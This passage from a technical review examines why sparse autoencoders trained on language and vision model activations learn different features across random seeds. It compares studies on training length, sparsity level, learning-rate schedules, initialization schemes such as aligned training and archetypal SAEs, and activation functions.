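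A lack of examples is a less convincing explanation. Unstable features are rarer than stable ones, but in the main experiment the average unstable feature still activated on 0.18% of tokens, or about 1.8 million times in a billion tokens of training. Some are much rarer than that, so they may still have had too few examples.

The height of the plateau is also less certain than its existence. In a separate comparison of layers and dictionary sizes, Gerasimov and colleagues report 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable features for the same layer and size that gave 9.8% and 52.2% in the main experiment. That 1.8-point difference in the unstable fraction is as large as the apparent gain from training ten times longer. The practical conclusion would still hold if the curve never flattened completely. If each tenfold increase in training removed another 1.8 percentage points, eliminating the unstable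 features would take more than 100 trillion tokens.

### When most of the dictionary dies

Sparsity level can matter far more than training length. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70m. They used three seeds at each of three values of k and compared the dictionaries at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, or roughly 1,500 to 30,500 steps. They call a latent stable if both other runs contain a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

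At k = 64 and k = 128, the stable fraction rose slowly at first, then steeply, then more slowly. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would produce this pattern if most cosines rose gradually and crossed it at around the same time. Among the latents that matched in both other runs or in neither, the stable share rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion. At k = 256, almost no latents were stable at any point.

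The dictionaries after 1 billion tokens show how different the k = 256 runs were. Lim and colleagues count a latent as live if it activates at least 100 times on 1.31 million held-out tokens. The last column is k divided by the number of live latents, which estimates how often each one is active.

| k | Latents that never activate | Live latents | Stable latents | Tokens that activate an average live latent |
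|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17% | 97.3% | 64.2% | 0.8% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 89.4% | 55.7% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 21.4% | 3.4% | 15% |

The 64% here is not directly comparable with the 52% that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2. A feature that reappears in any given run with probability 0.8 has a 0.64 probability of matching in both of two other runs, but practically no chance of matching in 91 out of 95. Many features that count as stable when compared with only two other runs would therefore fail the stricter test.

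At k = 256, training clearly failed. More than two-thirds of the dictionary was dead, even though Lim and colleagues used both standard countermeasures, the auxiliary loss and an encoder initialized as the transpose of the decoder. They don't report the reconstruction error, but an SAE with mostly dead latents is very unlikely to have reached the best available solution. Longer training didn't help either, so a flat curve can come from a failure that extra steps don't fix.

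Lim and colleagues argue that dead latents can't account for the low agreement, because only about 16% of the live latents were stable. They also tried a threshold adapted to each value of k, and the share of matches at k = 256 was still only 12.6% to 15%, compared with 65.7% to 83.5% for the other two values. These checks show that agreement was poor among the live latents, but they don't rule out the failed training as the cause, because those latents had to represent what the whole dictionary normally would. Each was active on about 15% of tokens, nearly twenty times as often as a live latent at k = 64. A latent that broad is probably a mixture of several features, and different seeds could easily mix them differently.

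High values of k may well produce multiple optima too. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as k rises. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, with agreement falling between k = 32 and k = 80 while explained variance improved. With 256 latents active in a space of only 512 dimensions, there should be many ways to reconstruct the same activation. Measuring how much this contributes would first require training an SAE at k = 256 whose latents stay alive.

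### More data or more steps?

In all these experiments, data and optimization steps increase together. Ghosh and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of data by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict test, with its threshold of 0.7.

| Model and type of SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
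|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Agreement with the reference rose in every case, most steeply for BatchTopK. Lower thresholds show that much of the rise was gradual. For BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B, the share of latents with a match above 0.3 rose from 34% at 5 million tokens to 73% at 50 million. Many latents therefore had a recognizable counterpart long before the two vectors were close enough to count as agreeing.

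Reconstruction improved much less. Ghosh and colleagues measure it by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how well the model still predicts the next token. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as it does with its original activations, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the average score was 0.007 below the reference at 5 million tokens and 0.002 below it at 50 million, and the latter gap was not statistically significant. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well as the reference with largely different features.

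The scale makes the difference between the scores look smaller than it is. In one BatchTopK configuration on Qwen3-8B, the score rose from 0.984 at 5 million tokens to 0.989 at 500 million, so the damage to the model's predictions fell by nearly a third, from 1.6% to 1.1%. The quality of the solution therefore improved as the features changed.

It is unclear whether Ghosh and colleagues held the number of training steps fixed, because two parts of their description conflict. They write that they did, and that they varied only the share of activations kept from each batch of fresh text. But they also write that they used each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048, which gives about 244,000 steps for 500 million activations and only about 2,400 for 5 million. To take 244,000 steps with 5 million activations, they would have had to reuse each one about 100 times or shrink the batches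 to about 20.

If the shorter runs did have fewer steps, their schedules may have differed too. BatchTopK training starts with a larger k and lowers it to the target over the first 1% of steps. In the 500-million-token configuration, that takes about 2,400 steps, which would be the entire length of the 5-million-token run. The learning rate would also have spent the first 1,000 of those steps warming up and would never have started to decay. If Ghosh and colleagues rescaled the schedule for each budget, these problems would disappear, but the shorter runs would still have fewer steps.

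They also do not state which seeds they used. Two of the three matched pairs they give as examples have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507), which suggests that the SAEs shared their starting weights. Each dictionary has at least 16,384 latents, so these matches would be very unlikely if the runs had started independently. Shared starting weights could inflate the agreement, especially at 5 million tokens, when some latents may have barely changed. The pair with index 2782 may be an example, since its vectors had an average cosine below 0.2 and its two latents responded to different things.

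The results are therefore good evidence that an SAE's features keep changing long after its reconstruction looks finished, but they don't show whether the cause is data or optimization. The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues depends on that distinction. The results also don't measure agreement between seeds. Comparing two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds would have shown how much agreement to expect when both runs have all the data. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 29% is far below that level or quite close to it.

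Because of an accident, the Pythia-160m runs in the study by Lim and colleagues stopped at 500 million tokens and resumed from the beginning of the same text, so the second half added training steps without new data. Any rise in agreement during that half would have come from further optimization. The SAEs finished with 67.2% stable latents, but the paper doesn't report the percentage at 500 million tokens, so we can't tell whether agreement rose. It would be easy to run this experiment deliberately by training one group of seeds on new text and another on the same text twice, for the same number of steps.

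### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Typical schedules raise it from zero during a short warmup, hold it at a peak, and lower it toward zero at the end. Without that final decay, runs can stay scattered around the same optimum, and their agreement would then level off even if the objective had only one best solution.

A model with a single weight w shows how this happens. Suppose the best value is 0 and the loss is ½hw², where h measures how sharply the loss curves. Each step uses a random batch, so the gradient is hw plus some noise ξ with variance s². With a learning rate η, one step of ordinary gradient descent changes w to

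(1 − ηh)w − ηξ

The first term pulls the weight toward 0, and the second knocks it away again. After many steps, the two effects balance, and the variance of w settles at

ηs² / (h(2 − ηh)) ≈ ηs² / (2h)

where the approximation holds for a small learning rate. The number of steps doesn't appear in the result, so training for longer at the same rate doesn't bring the weight any closer to its best value. Reducing the rate does. The average loss is also about ηs²/4 above the minimum, so decay should lower the loss as well.

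Lowering the learning rate could greatly increase measured agreement. Suppose noise alone gives each of two runs an error of r = 0.8, so that their cosine is 0.61. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would also cut r² to a tenth, raising the cosine to 0.94. The pair would go from below the 0.7 threshold to a close match, even though the solution the runs fluctuate around had not changed.

However, this explanation assumes that the noise differs between runs. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all showed every seed the same data in the same order. If two runs are near the same optimum and receive the same noise, the noise cancels in the difference between their weights. That difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηh at each step, so the runs converge to the same weights even with a constant learning rate. The cancellation is inexact in real SAEs, because the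 noise depends on the weights and a small change in them can alter which latents TopK selects. Even so, the shared order makes scatter a less likely explanation for the 8% plateau. It may also inflate the agreement that these studies report. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a shared order probably makes seeds easier to match, but they did not test different orders.

If the learning rate decays too early, the steps become too small to reach a better solution, and both loss and agreement level off because the weights have almost stopped changing. A plateau is therefore more informative if it appears under several schedules.

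Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of peak learning rate, warmup or decay that measures agreement between seeds. Song and colleagues tuned their SAEs for agreement, but they varied the sparsity level and penalties and kept the learning rate at 0.0003. The main studies used the following settings:

| Study | Training tokens | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 8 billion in the main runs | about 122,000 | not stated |
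| Gerasimov and colleagues | 10 million to 10 billion | about 1,200 to 1.2 million | not stated |
| Song and colleagues | 500 million | 244,140 | 0.0003, with 1,000 warmup steps and decay over the last fifth of training |
| Lim and colleagues | 50 million to 1 billion | about 1,500 to 30,500 | 0.001, with no schedule mentioned |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 5 to 500 million | about 2,400 to 244,000, if they used each activation once | 1,000 warmup steps and decay over the last fifth of training |

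These differences affect how we read the curves. Song and colleagues lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of training, so any gain in agreement then could have come from the decay rather than the extra steps. Lim and colleagues compared checkpoints from the middle of a run, apparently at the full learning rate. Gerasimov and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each budget, so each SAE could have had its own complete schedule, but they don't specify this when describing their setup.

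The missing experiment would take little compute. A researcher could take several runs with different seeds that had reached a plateau at a constant learning rate, continue half of them at that rate, and lower the rate to zero for the rest. If agreement rose and the loss fell only in the second group, scatter from the constant rate had at least partly caused the plateau. If the loss fell but agreement didn't change, the runs had settled more precisely into different solutions. Giving each seed its own data order would make the test stricter, because the runs would no longer share noise that could cancel out when they are compared.

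## Changing the starting point and tying the encoder to the decoder

In most of these experiments, the runs differ only in their starting weights, so those weights are an obvious thing to improve. A better start could both lower the loss and raise agreement, but giving every run the same start can raise agreement even if it doesn't lower the loss.

### Tied initialization

Tied initialization sets the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, up to scale, so each latent starts out writing the same direction that it detects. Training does not enforce the tie, so a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can diverge from the first step.

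Gao and colleagues used it to prevent dead latents, and a simple calculation shows why it might help. Take a latent with the unit encoder vector u, and suppose it is the only one active on the input x. Its value is a = u·x. If it writes along u, the squared error falls from ‖x‖² to

‖x − au‖² = ‖x‖² − a²

If a latent's decoder vector is instead an unrelated random unit vector v, the error becomes ‖x‖² − 2a(v·x) + a². The middle term averages to zero over random choices of v, so the latent increases the error by a² on average, whereas a tied latent reduces it from the start. Training can limit this increase by making the untied latent activate less, but some latents may never recover.

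Gao and colleagues found in ablations on GPT-2 that tied initialization and the auxiliary loss accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. Tied initialization also substantially lowered the reconstruction error of an SAE with about 128,000 latents. This is fairly direct evidence of optimization failure, because the architecture and loss function were the same with either initialization, so the SAEs that started untied could have reached the better solution but didn't.

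However, tied initialization doesn't make different seeds start any closer together, because each seed still draws its own random directions. Paulo and Belrose used it in the runs that shared only 42% of their latents. Lim and colleagues used it too. At k = 64, almost none of their latents were dead, but more than a third still failed to match in both of the other seeds, so having few dead latents doesn't make seeds agree. Dead latents were also rare in the eight runs described in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which used tied initialization and an auxiliary loss and had at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

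A latent can also be nearly useless without being dead. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, some latents in BatchTopK SAEs activated very rarely when the sparsity level was low, despite the auxiliary loss. The paper takes this as a sign that training settles into poor local minima. This is plausible, but confirming it would require reaching a lower loss from a different starting point.

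The only ablation that measured agreement without tied initialization comes from *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. It used images of handwritten digits, SAEs with 1,568 latents, and three seeds. Without tied initialization or unit-length decoder vectors, almost no features passed the strict matching test. With both, 1.9% of live features passed. We can't tell which change helped, but even their combined effect was small. Adding a penalty on weight size raised the share to 22.5%.

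### Aligned training

*Aligned Training*, by Michał Brzozowski and Neo Christopher Chung, proposes keeping each latent's encoder and decoder vectors partly tied throughout training by fixing their inner product at one.

The reason for choosing one comes from the smallest possible case, an SAE with one latent, one input x, no biases and no sparsity penalty. Call the encoder vector v and the decoder vector u. Perfect reconstruction requires

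x = (v·x)u

so x must be a positive multiple of u, say cu. Substituting this gives cu = c(v·u)u, and therefore v·u = 1. If the latent receives its own decoder vector as input, it should return exactly 1.

Nothing forces the latents in a normal SAE to behave this way. In public SAEs for three language models, Brzozowski and Chung found that the inner products formed two clusters, one for well-aligned latents and one near zero. A latent in the second cluster writes a direction that it barely responds to. Such latents seem to recur less. In an SAE on Pythia, the inner product had a correlation of 0.65 with the cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour in a larger SAE. Its correlation with interpretability was weaker, at 0.32.

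To enforce the constraint, the method gives each latent a free vector z and adds a multiple of the decoder vector to it:

v = z + αu

Requiring u·v = 1 means that u·z + α‖u‖² = 1, so

α = (1 − u·z) / ‖u‖²

Substituting α back in gives

v = u/‖u‖² + [z − (u·z)u/‖u‖²]

The first term is a fixed amount of the decoder vector, and the bracket contains the part of z perpendicular to it. The formula projects z onto the flat surface of all encoder vectors whose inner product with u is one. Gradient descent adjusts z and u as usual, and the encoder meets this constraint at every step without an extra penalty or hyperparameter.

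For example, if the decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8) and z is (0, 0.5), then u·z is 0.4, α is 0.6, and the encoder vector is (0.36, 0.98), whose inner product with the decoder vector is 1. Another choice of z gives the encoder vector (0, 1.25), which also meets the constraint but doesn't respond to a second feature at (1, 0). An encoder vector identical to the decoder vector would respond to that feature with a value of 0.6.

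This remaining freedom is useful because it lets the encoder adjust so that latents with similar decoder vectors respond less to each other's features. A forum post by k uhlig quotes an earlier finding that trained encoders do this. Full weight tying, which keeps the encoder equal to the decoder's transpose throughout training, prevents these adjustments. In *Aligned Training*'s comparison, full tying reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse on both Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

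Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on 50 million tokens. Aligned training improved the reconstruction of ReLU SAEs on both models at every dictionary size and sparsity penalty they tried. About 20% of latents were dead in the standard ReLU SAEs with 4,000 latents, compared with almost none after aligned training. The improvements persisted on Gemma when they increased training to 500 million tokens.

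The higher agreement of aligned TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, mentioned earlier, was measured at layer 12 with 65,000 latents and k = 20, using the mean nearest-neighbour cosine between decoder vectors. The paper shows this only as a curve, so the size of the gain is hard to state. It also argues that the starting weights can't be responsible because the gap in agreement opens early. That argument is weak, since an effect of the starting weights would appear early too. The gap also widened as training went on, which is better evidence that the starting weights aren't responsible.

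### Better solutions or fewer solutions?

Lower loss together with higher agreement suggests optimization failure, unless the constraint ruled out alternatives. Every aligned SAE is also an ordinary SAE, because the constraint only limits which encoder weights it can use, so the best ordinary SAE must be at least as good as the best aligned one. If aligned training reaches a lower reconstruction error at the same k, ordinary training missed a better solution.

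For TopK, Brzozowski and Chung report such an improvement on Gemma with 65,000 latents in the "low-sparsity regime", which elsewhere in the paper means few active latents. Their agreement experiment uses k = 20, so it probably falls in this regime. The inference is weaker for ReLU SAEs, because they minimize reconstruction error plus a penalty and the comparison covers only reconstruction.

The constraint doesn't narrow the set of dictionaries much. It removes one dimension from each encoder vector, out of 2,304 on Gemma, and leaves the decoder vectors free to point in any direction. In the earlier example of activations spread evenly around a plane, each latent's encoder and decoder vectors are the same unit vector. Every rotation of the dictionary therefore already satisfies the constraint, and two aligned runs would disagree as much as two ordinary ones.

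For this reason, the paper's own explanation is not very convincing. It says that seeds disagree because several regions have equal loss, and that the constraint removes a rotational freedom that lets seeds settle in different regions. But the constraint doesn't stop a dictionary from rotating, and if the losses were equal, reconstruction wouldn't be expected to improve. A better explanation is that aligned training prevents latents from getting stuck with largely unrelated encoder and decoder directions. Such latents waste part of the dictionary, and their directions depend heavily on the seed.

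Some of the gain in agreement probably comes just from having fewer dead latents. The average covers the whole dictionary, so an SAE with many dead latents will score poorly even if its live latents agree well. The paper doesn't report agreement among live latents or whether the TopK baseline used tied initialization or the auxiliary loss. If it used neither, aligned training may mostly be reducing dead latents, a problem that the SAEs of Lim and colleagues no longer had at k = 64.

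A researcher could separate these effects by removing the constraint from trained aligned SAEs and continuing to train them as ordinary SAEs. If agreement stayed high and the loss didn't rise, the constraint would have led the runs to better solutions that last without it. If agreement dropped while the loss kept falling, the agreement would have depended on the constraint.

### Archetypal SAEs

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) took a more restrictive approach, requiring each decoder vector to be a weighted average of data points, an idea from archetypal analysis, a statistical method. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the data. An ordinary decoder vector can point in a direction unrelated to the data, and Fel and colleagues argue that this freedom lets small changes in the starting weights produce very different dictionaries.

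Using every activation would be impractical, since their main vision model, DINOv2, produces more than 250 million in one pass over the training images. They therefore group the activations into 32,000 clusters with the k-means algorithm and use the mean of each cluster, its centroid. If c_j is the jth centroid, the decoder vector of latent i is

d_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j + λ_i

where the weights w_ij are never negative and add up to one for each latent. The correction λ_i has a length of at most δ. It lets the vector move slightly outside the hull of the centroids, which don't reach the extremes of the data. Fel and colleagues call the version with this correction a relaxed archetypal SAE.

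On DINOv2 with 2,000 latents, the mean matched cosine between runs was 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for TopK, while the explained variance was almost the same (89.3% and 89.5%). Older methods such as convex matrix factorization also had high agreement (0.933) but explained only 55.5% of the variance.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the features were meaningful. They made collages of four objects, passed them through a vision model, and checked whether each object got its own latent. The relaxed archetypal SAE had an accuracy of 0.945 on DINOv2, compared with 0.814 for TopK. They also compared dictionaries with the directions that image classifiers use to recognize each class. The archetypal SAEs usually came closer, but with 512 latents on one model, the most relaxed version scored 0.117 and TopK scored 0.168.

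### Runs that started with the same decoder

The comparison of agreement had a serious flaw. In the published pseudocode, each latent starts with a weight of one on a single centroid and a correction of zero, so its decoder vector is that centroid. Every seed uses the same centroids, so two archetypal runs have identical dictionaries before training, while the TopK runs they were compared with start from different random ones.

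Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, tested how much this mattered. They argue that agreement at the end of training is evidence that the data determine the dictionary only if that agreement comes from stabilization. Runs with the same starting decoder can't show that it does. The archetypal runs differed in their encoders and data order, but the measure of agreement compares only decoders.

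To test for stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung gave each run its own random start and tracked the distance between the dictionaries during training. They used layer 6 of Pythia 160M, with 4,096 latents, k = 20 and 50 million tokens. They defined the distance as one minus the cosine similarity between a decoder vector and its nearest neighbour in the other run, averaged over all latents.

With the original shared start, the distance between archetypal runs stayed at zero throughout. When Brzozowski and Chung randomized the weights and corrections, the distance began at 0.88, about what we would expect from unrelated directions, and fell to about 0.35. Ordinary TopK runs with random starts got closer, reaching about 0.17. So archetypal SAEs do stabilize, but the constraint didn't help them stabilize in this experiment.

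Brzozowski and Chung say the archetypal runs converged at roughly half the rate of the ordinary ones, which somewhat overstates the difference. If the ordinary runs also began near 0.88, their distance fell by about 0.71, while the archetypal runs' distance fell by about 0.53, three-quarters as much. The archetypal runs' final distance was about twice that of the ordinary runs.

They then removed the constraint but kept the shared start. For this experiment, they followed the public example code of Fel and colleagues, trained for 20 passes over the data, and used a distance based on one-to-one Hungarian matching.

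| Type of SAE and start | Distance on DINOv2 | Explained variance on DINOv2 | Distance on Pythia 160M | Explained variance on Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal with the constraint removed, shared centroids | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| Ordinary TopK, shared centroids | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

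The last two rows match exactly because removing the constraint turns an archetypal SAE into an ordinary one that starts from centroids. This match checks the code but adds no separate evidence. Compared with the full archetypal SAE, removing the constraint brought the runs closer together and improved reconstruction on both models, so the shared start was enough to produce the high agreement.

The table also shows that ordinary SAEs' dictionaries still depended on their starting point at the end of training. On Pythia, runs that began with identical dictionaries ended 0.112 apart, while runs that began far apart ended 0.200 apart. The difference is much larger on DINOv2. This means that either the data doesn't determine a single dictionary or training hadn't finished finding it.

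The runs that agreed more didn't reach better solutions. On Pythia, runs from random starts explained 93.7% of the variance and runs from shared centroids explained 91.4%, while on DINOv2 the two were nearly equal. This is evidence for multiple optima, because the shared start seems to lead training to one of several solutions of similar quality. The evidence is limited because the DINOv2 runs used only pictures of rabbits, and possibly none of the runs reached the lowest loss available.

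### What remains of the archetypal case

The ablation was much smaller than Fel and colleagues' experiments. It covered one class of images and one layer of one language model, without a search over settings, and Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that longer training could change the ranking. The archetypal SAE also reconstructed Pythia's activations far worse than TopK, whereas the relaxed version had nearly matched TopK in the original study. A poorly tuned archetypal SAE might stabilize more slowly than a well-tuned one. Brzozowski and Chung also have their own competing method, aligned training.

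These objections make 0.35 less certain, but they don't make the original comparison valid. Larger models and longer training can't show that runs converge if their dictionaries started out identical. Fel and colleagues would have to repeat their main experiment with independent starts, for example by computing each run's centroids from a separate sample of images. They would also have to start the ordinary TopK runs from centroids, so that both methods had the same advantage.

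The tests of meaning don't depend on agreement between seeds, so the archetypal constraint could still be useful for finding good features. The centroids alone don't fully explain the results on the collages, because k-means by itself had an accuracy of only 0.768 on DINOv2. But the original comparison doesn't include an ordinary SAE that starts from those centroids, which might do much better than one that starts at random.

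### When activations are far from the origin

Archetypal SAEs have a second problem because cosine similarity depends on angles measured from the origin. If the activations have a large mean, every centroid includes it, so the cosine similarity between centroids is high even if their deviations from the mean are unrelated.

Suppose two decoder vectors are the mean activation plus deviations perpendicular to it. Let each deviation be r times as long as the mean, and let c be the cosine between the two deviations. The cosine between the full vectors is then

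(1 + r²c) / (1 + r²)

When the deviations are unrelated, c is zero and the measured cosine is 1/(1 + r²). Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.362 between different centroids on Pythia 160M and 0.298 on DINOv2. After they subtracted the mean from the activations, both averages were almost exactly zero.

With Pythia's average of 0.362, r² is about 1.76. Two vectors would then pass the usual 0.7 threshold even if the cosine between their deviations was only 0.53. The inflation is greatest for unrelated vectors and disappears for identical ones, so it raises low agreement scores more than high ones. It mainly affects dictionaries that stay close to the data points, because an ordinary SAE can put the mean in its decoder bias and its random starting vectors don't contain the mean.

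It is unclear how far this affected the published results. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized every coordinate of the activations, which would have removed the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library, but the paper's experiments may still have included it.

The inflation was probably modest. In the original paper, Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.89 for the relaxed archetypal dictionary on DINOv2. The stable rank is the total squared length of the dictionary vectors divided by the largest amount that lies along any single direction, so no direction accounts for more than 1/5.89, or 17%, of the total. If the vectors had equal lengths, a shared mean of that size would raise a cosine of 0.54 by only about 0.08. That is far too little to explain a rise from 0.542 to 0.927, so the shared start is the more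 likely cause. Brzozowski and Chung also centred the activations in their own experiments, so this problem doesn't affect their ablation.

However, centring weakens the geometric argument for archetypal SAEs. The average of the centroids, weighted by cluster size, is the mean of the data, which centring moves to the origin. If the centroids span the whole space, the origin then lies inside their convex hull, so the hull contains vectors in every direction. The constraint limits how long a decoder vector can be, but it doesn't exclude any direction, and a larger latent value can make up for a short vector.

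Two archetypal SAEs on centred data therefore have the same choice of directions as two ordinary ones, so something other than missing directions must cause the poor reconstruction on Pythia. Short vectors require weighting many centroids so that they nearly cancel out, and training may struggle to find those weights. Without centring, the hull can exclude directions, but the ones it allows tend to share a component along the mean, so cosine similarity overstates how well they agree.

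### Starting from the model's own weights

The shared starting point can come from the language model itself. 菊谷, 北田 and 原 (2026), in *MLPの重みを反映したSparse Autoencoderの初期化手法の提案*, took it from the feedforward block of the layer they were studying. Like an SAE, this block outputs a weighted sum of vectors, so those vectors are reasonable candidates for a dictionary. The weights in the sum can be negative but SAE latents can't, so the method includes each vector and its opposite. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the block has 9,216 vectors, which gives an SAE with 18,432 latents.

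They trained JumpReLU SAEs on 500 million tokens with two seeds, each with a different data order. With about 320 latents active per input, many matched latents from ordinary runs had cosine similarities above 0.6, but another group had similarities around 0.2. With the new starting point, nearly all were close to 1.0. The two methods scored similarly on SAEBench, a set of eight tests covering reconstruction, interpretability and the effects of changing latents.

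This is an easy, practical fix for a researcher who only needs reproducible features. Both runs start with the same decoder, as the archetypal runs did, so comparing them doesn't test stabilization. The ordinary runs disagreed with one another but had similar scores, which suggests that very different dictionaries can perform about equally well. Testing a starting dictionary built from features pooled over many runs would also require a comparison between independently built starts.

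菊谷 and colleagues don't report how far the decoder vectors moved from the model's weights during training. If they hardly moved, the two seeds agree mainly because both started from the same dictionary, and the features may reflect the layout of the feedforward block more than anything the SAE learned from the activations.

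## Changing the activation function or the objective

Training for longer, or from a different initialization, leaves the loss function unchanged, so a lower loss means a better solution to the same problem. A new activation function or penalty changes the problem, so if runs with different seeds then agree more, the reason may be that training became easier or that the new problem has fewer good solutions.

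Agreement alone can't separate these two possibilities. Reconstruction error helps, because a run that missed a much better dictionary should have a higher error than one that found it.

### Five types of SAE on the same activations

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. Four are ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The fifth, HierarchicalTopK, trains one dictionary at several values of k at once, so the first few active latents must give a good reconstruction on their own.

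| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
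| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about the same number of active latents, ReLU had 0.3% unstable features and TopK had 9.8%, but ReLU left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. The closest match in reconstruction is between ReLU with 91 active latents and TopK with 32. ReLU still had far fewer unstable features (0.6% against 5.3%), but it used nearly three times as many active latents and reconstructed slightly less well.

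JumpReLU reduced the share of unstable features with much less loss of explained variance. Interpolating between neighboring TopK results suggests that a TopK SAE with 58 active latents would explain about 0.888 of the variance and have about 9% unstable features. JumpReLU with 58 explained 0.884 and had 3.4%. With 93 active latents, it matched the explained variance of TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable features. The advantage disappeared at about 30 active latents, where JumpReLU had nearly the same share of unstable features as TopK and a worse reconstruction.

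HierarchicalTopK also had fewer unstable features than TopK, but its explained variance was lower. With 64 active latents, it had an explained variance of 0.876, and 2.8% of its features were unstable. A TopK SAE would need only about 43 active latents to match that explained variance, but about 7% of its features would be unstable.

BatchTopK and TopK gave almost identical results. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the hard limit on active latents is the main source of seed dependence, whether it applies to each token or to a whole batch. That can't be the full explanation, because HierarchicalTopK also has a hard limit.

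None of the more reproducible types reconstructed better than TopK at similar sparsity. If they agreed more because they had found a much better dictionary that TopK training kept missing, they should have. The result is easier to explain if TopK has multiple optima, meaning many dictionaries that are about equally good, and the other objectives single out one of them. This isn't conclusive, because the types also compute the latents' values differently, and even a good dictionary reconstructs badly if those values are wrong.

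### How a penalty can break ties

A small example shows how TopK can have multiple optima that a penalty removes. Suppose the activations contain two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together, and the SAE has two latents. With k = 1, only the dictionary made of those two directions gives zero error. With k = 2, the decoder vectors (0.96, −0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96) work just as well, because

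(1, 0) ≈ 1.14 × (0.96, −0.28) + 0.33 × (−0.28, 0.96)

and the same holds for (0, 1) with the coefficients swapped. Many other pairs of vectors also give zero error, including some that point almost 90 degrees away from the true features. TopK allows both latents to be active at no cost, so all these dictionaries tie and the seed decides among them.

An L1 penalty breaks the tie between the two dictionaries because the true one reconstructs (1, 0) with a single latent of value 1, while the alternative needs values that add up to 1.47. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU, also separates them, since the alternative uses two latents instead of one.

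The two penalties have different side effects. Take an input that is a times a latent's unit decoder vector, and let z be the latent's value. With the L1 penalty, the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. Every active latent is therefore too small by λ/2, and the reconstruction suffers even if the dictionary is perfect. With a penalty of λ for being active at all, the loss is a² if the latent is off and λ if it is on with z = a. The latent should turn on when a exceeds √λ, and its value needs no shrinking. JumpReLU can approximate this rule with its learned thresholds, which may be why it reconstructs so much better than ReLU and still agrees more than TopK at higher sparsity levels.

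BatchTopK doesn't fit this account well. Its limit applies to the whole batch, so a dictionary that needs only one latent for an easy input can use more latents on harder ones. That should also break ties, yet BatchTopK was no more stable than TopK. One possible reason is that its gradient doesn't directly push the dictionary to use fewer latents. The L1 penalty pushes down every active latent at every step, whereas BatchTopK just keeps the largest values. If that is the reason, the best BatchTopK solutions might agree with each other more than the trained dictionaries did, and some of the disagreement between runs would be due to optimization failure.

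Paulo and Belrose suggest a different cause, the discontinuity of TopK. In the toy dictionary with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 3) gives the last two latents the same value of 3. With k = 1, a tiny change in the input can switch which of them is selected, moving the output from about (0, 3) to about (1.8, 2.4). The squared error is 1 for both outputs, so the loss doesn't jump, but only the selected latent gets a gradient from the input. A slight, seed-dependent advantage early in training could therefore decide which latent specializes in such inputs.

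This probably happens, but it doesn't explain the ranking in the table. JumpReLU is also discontinuous, because a latent jumps from zero to its threshold value, and HierarchicalTopK selects latents much as TopK does. Yet at around 60 active latents, each had fewer than half as many unstable features as TopK.

### Agreement falls as k grows

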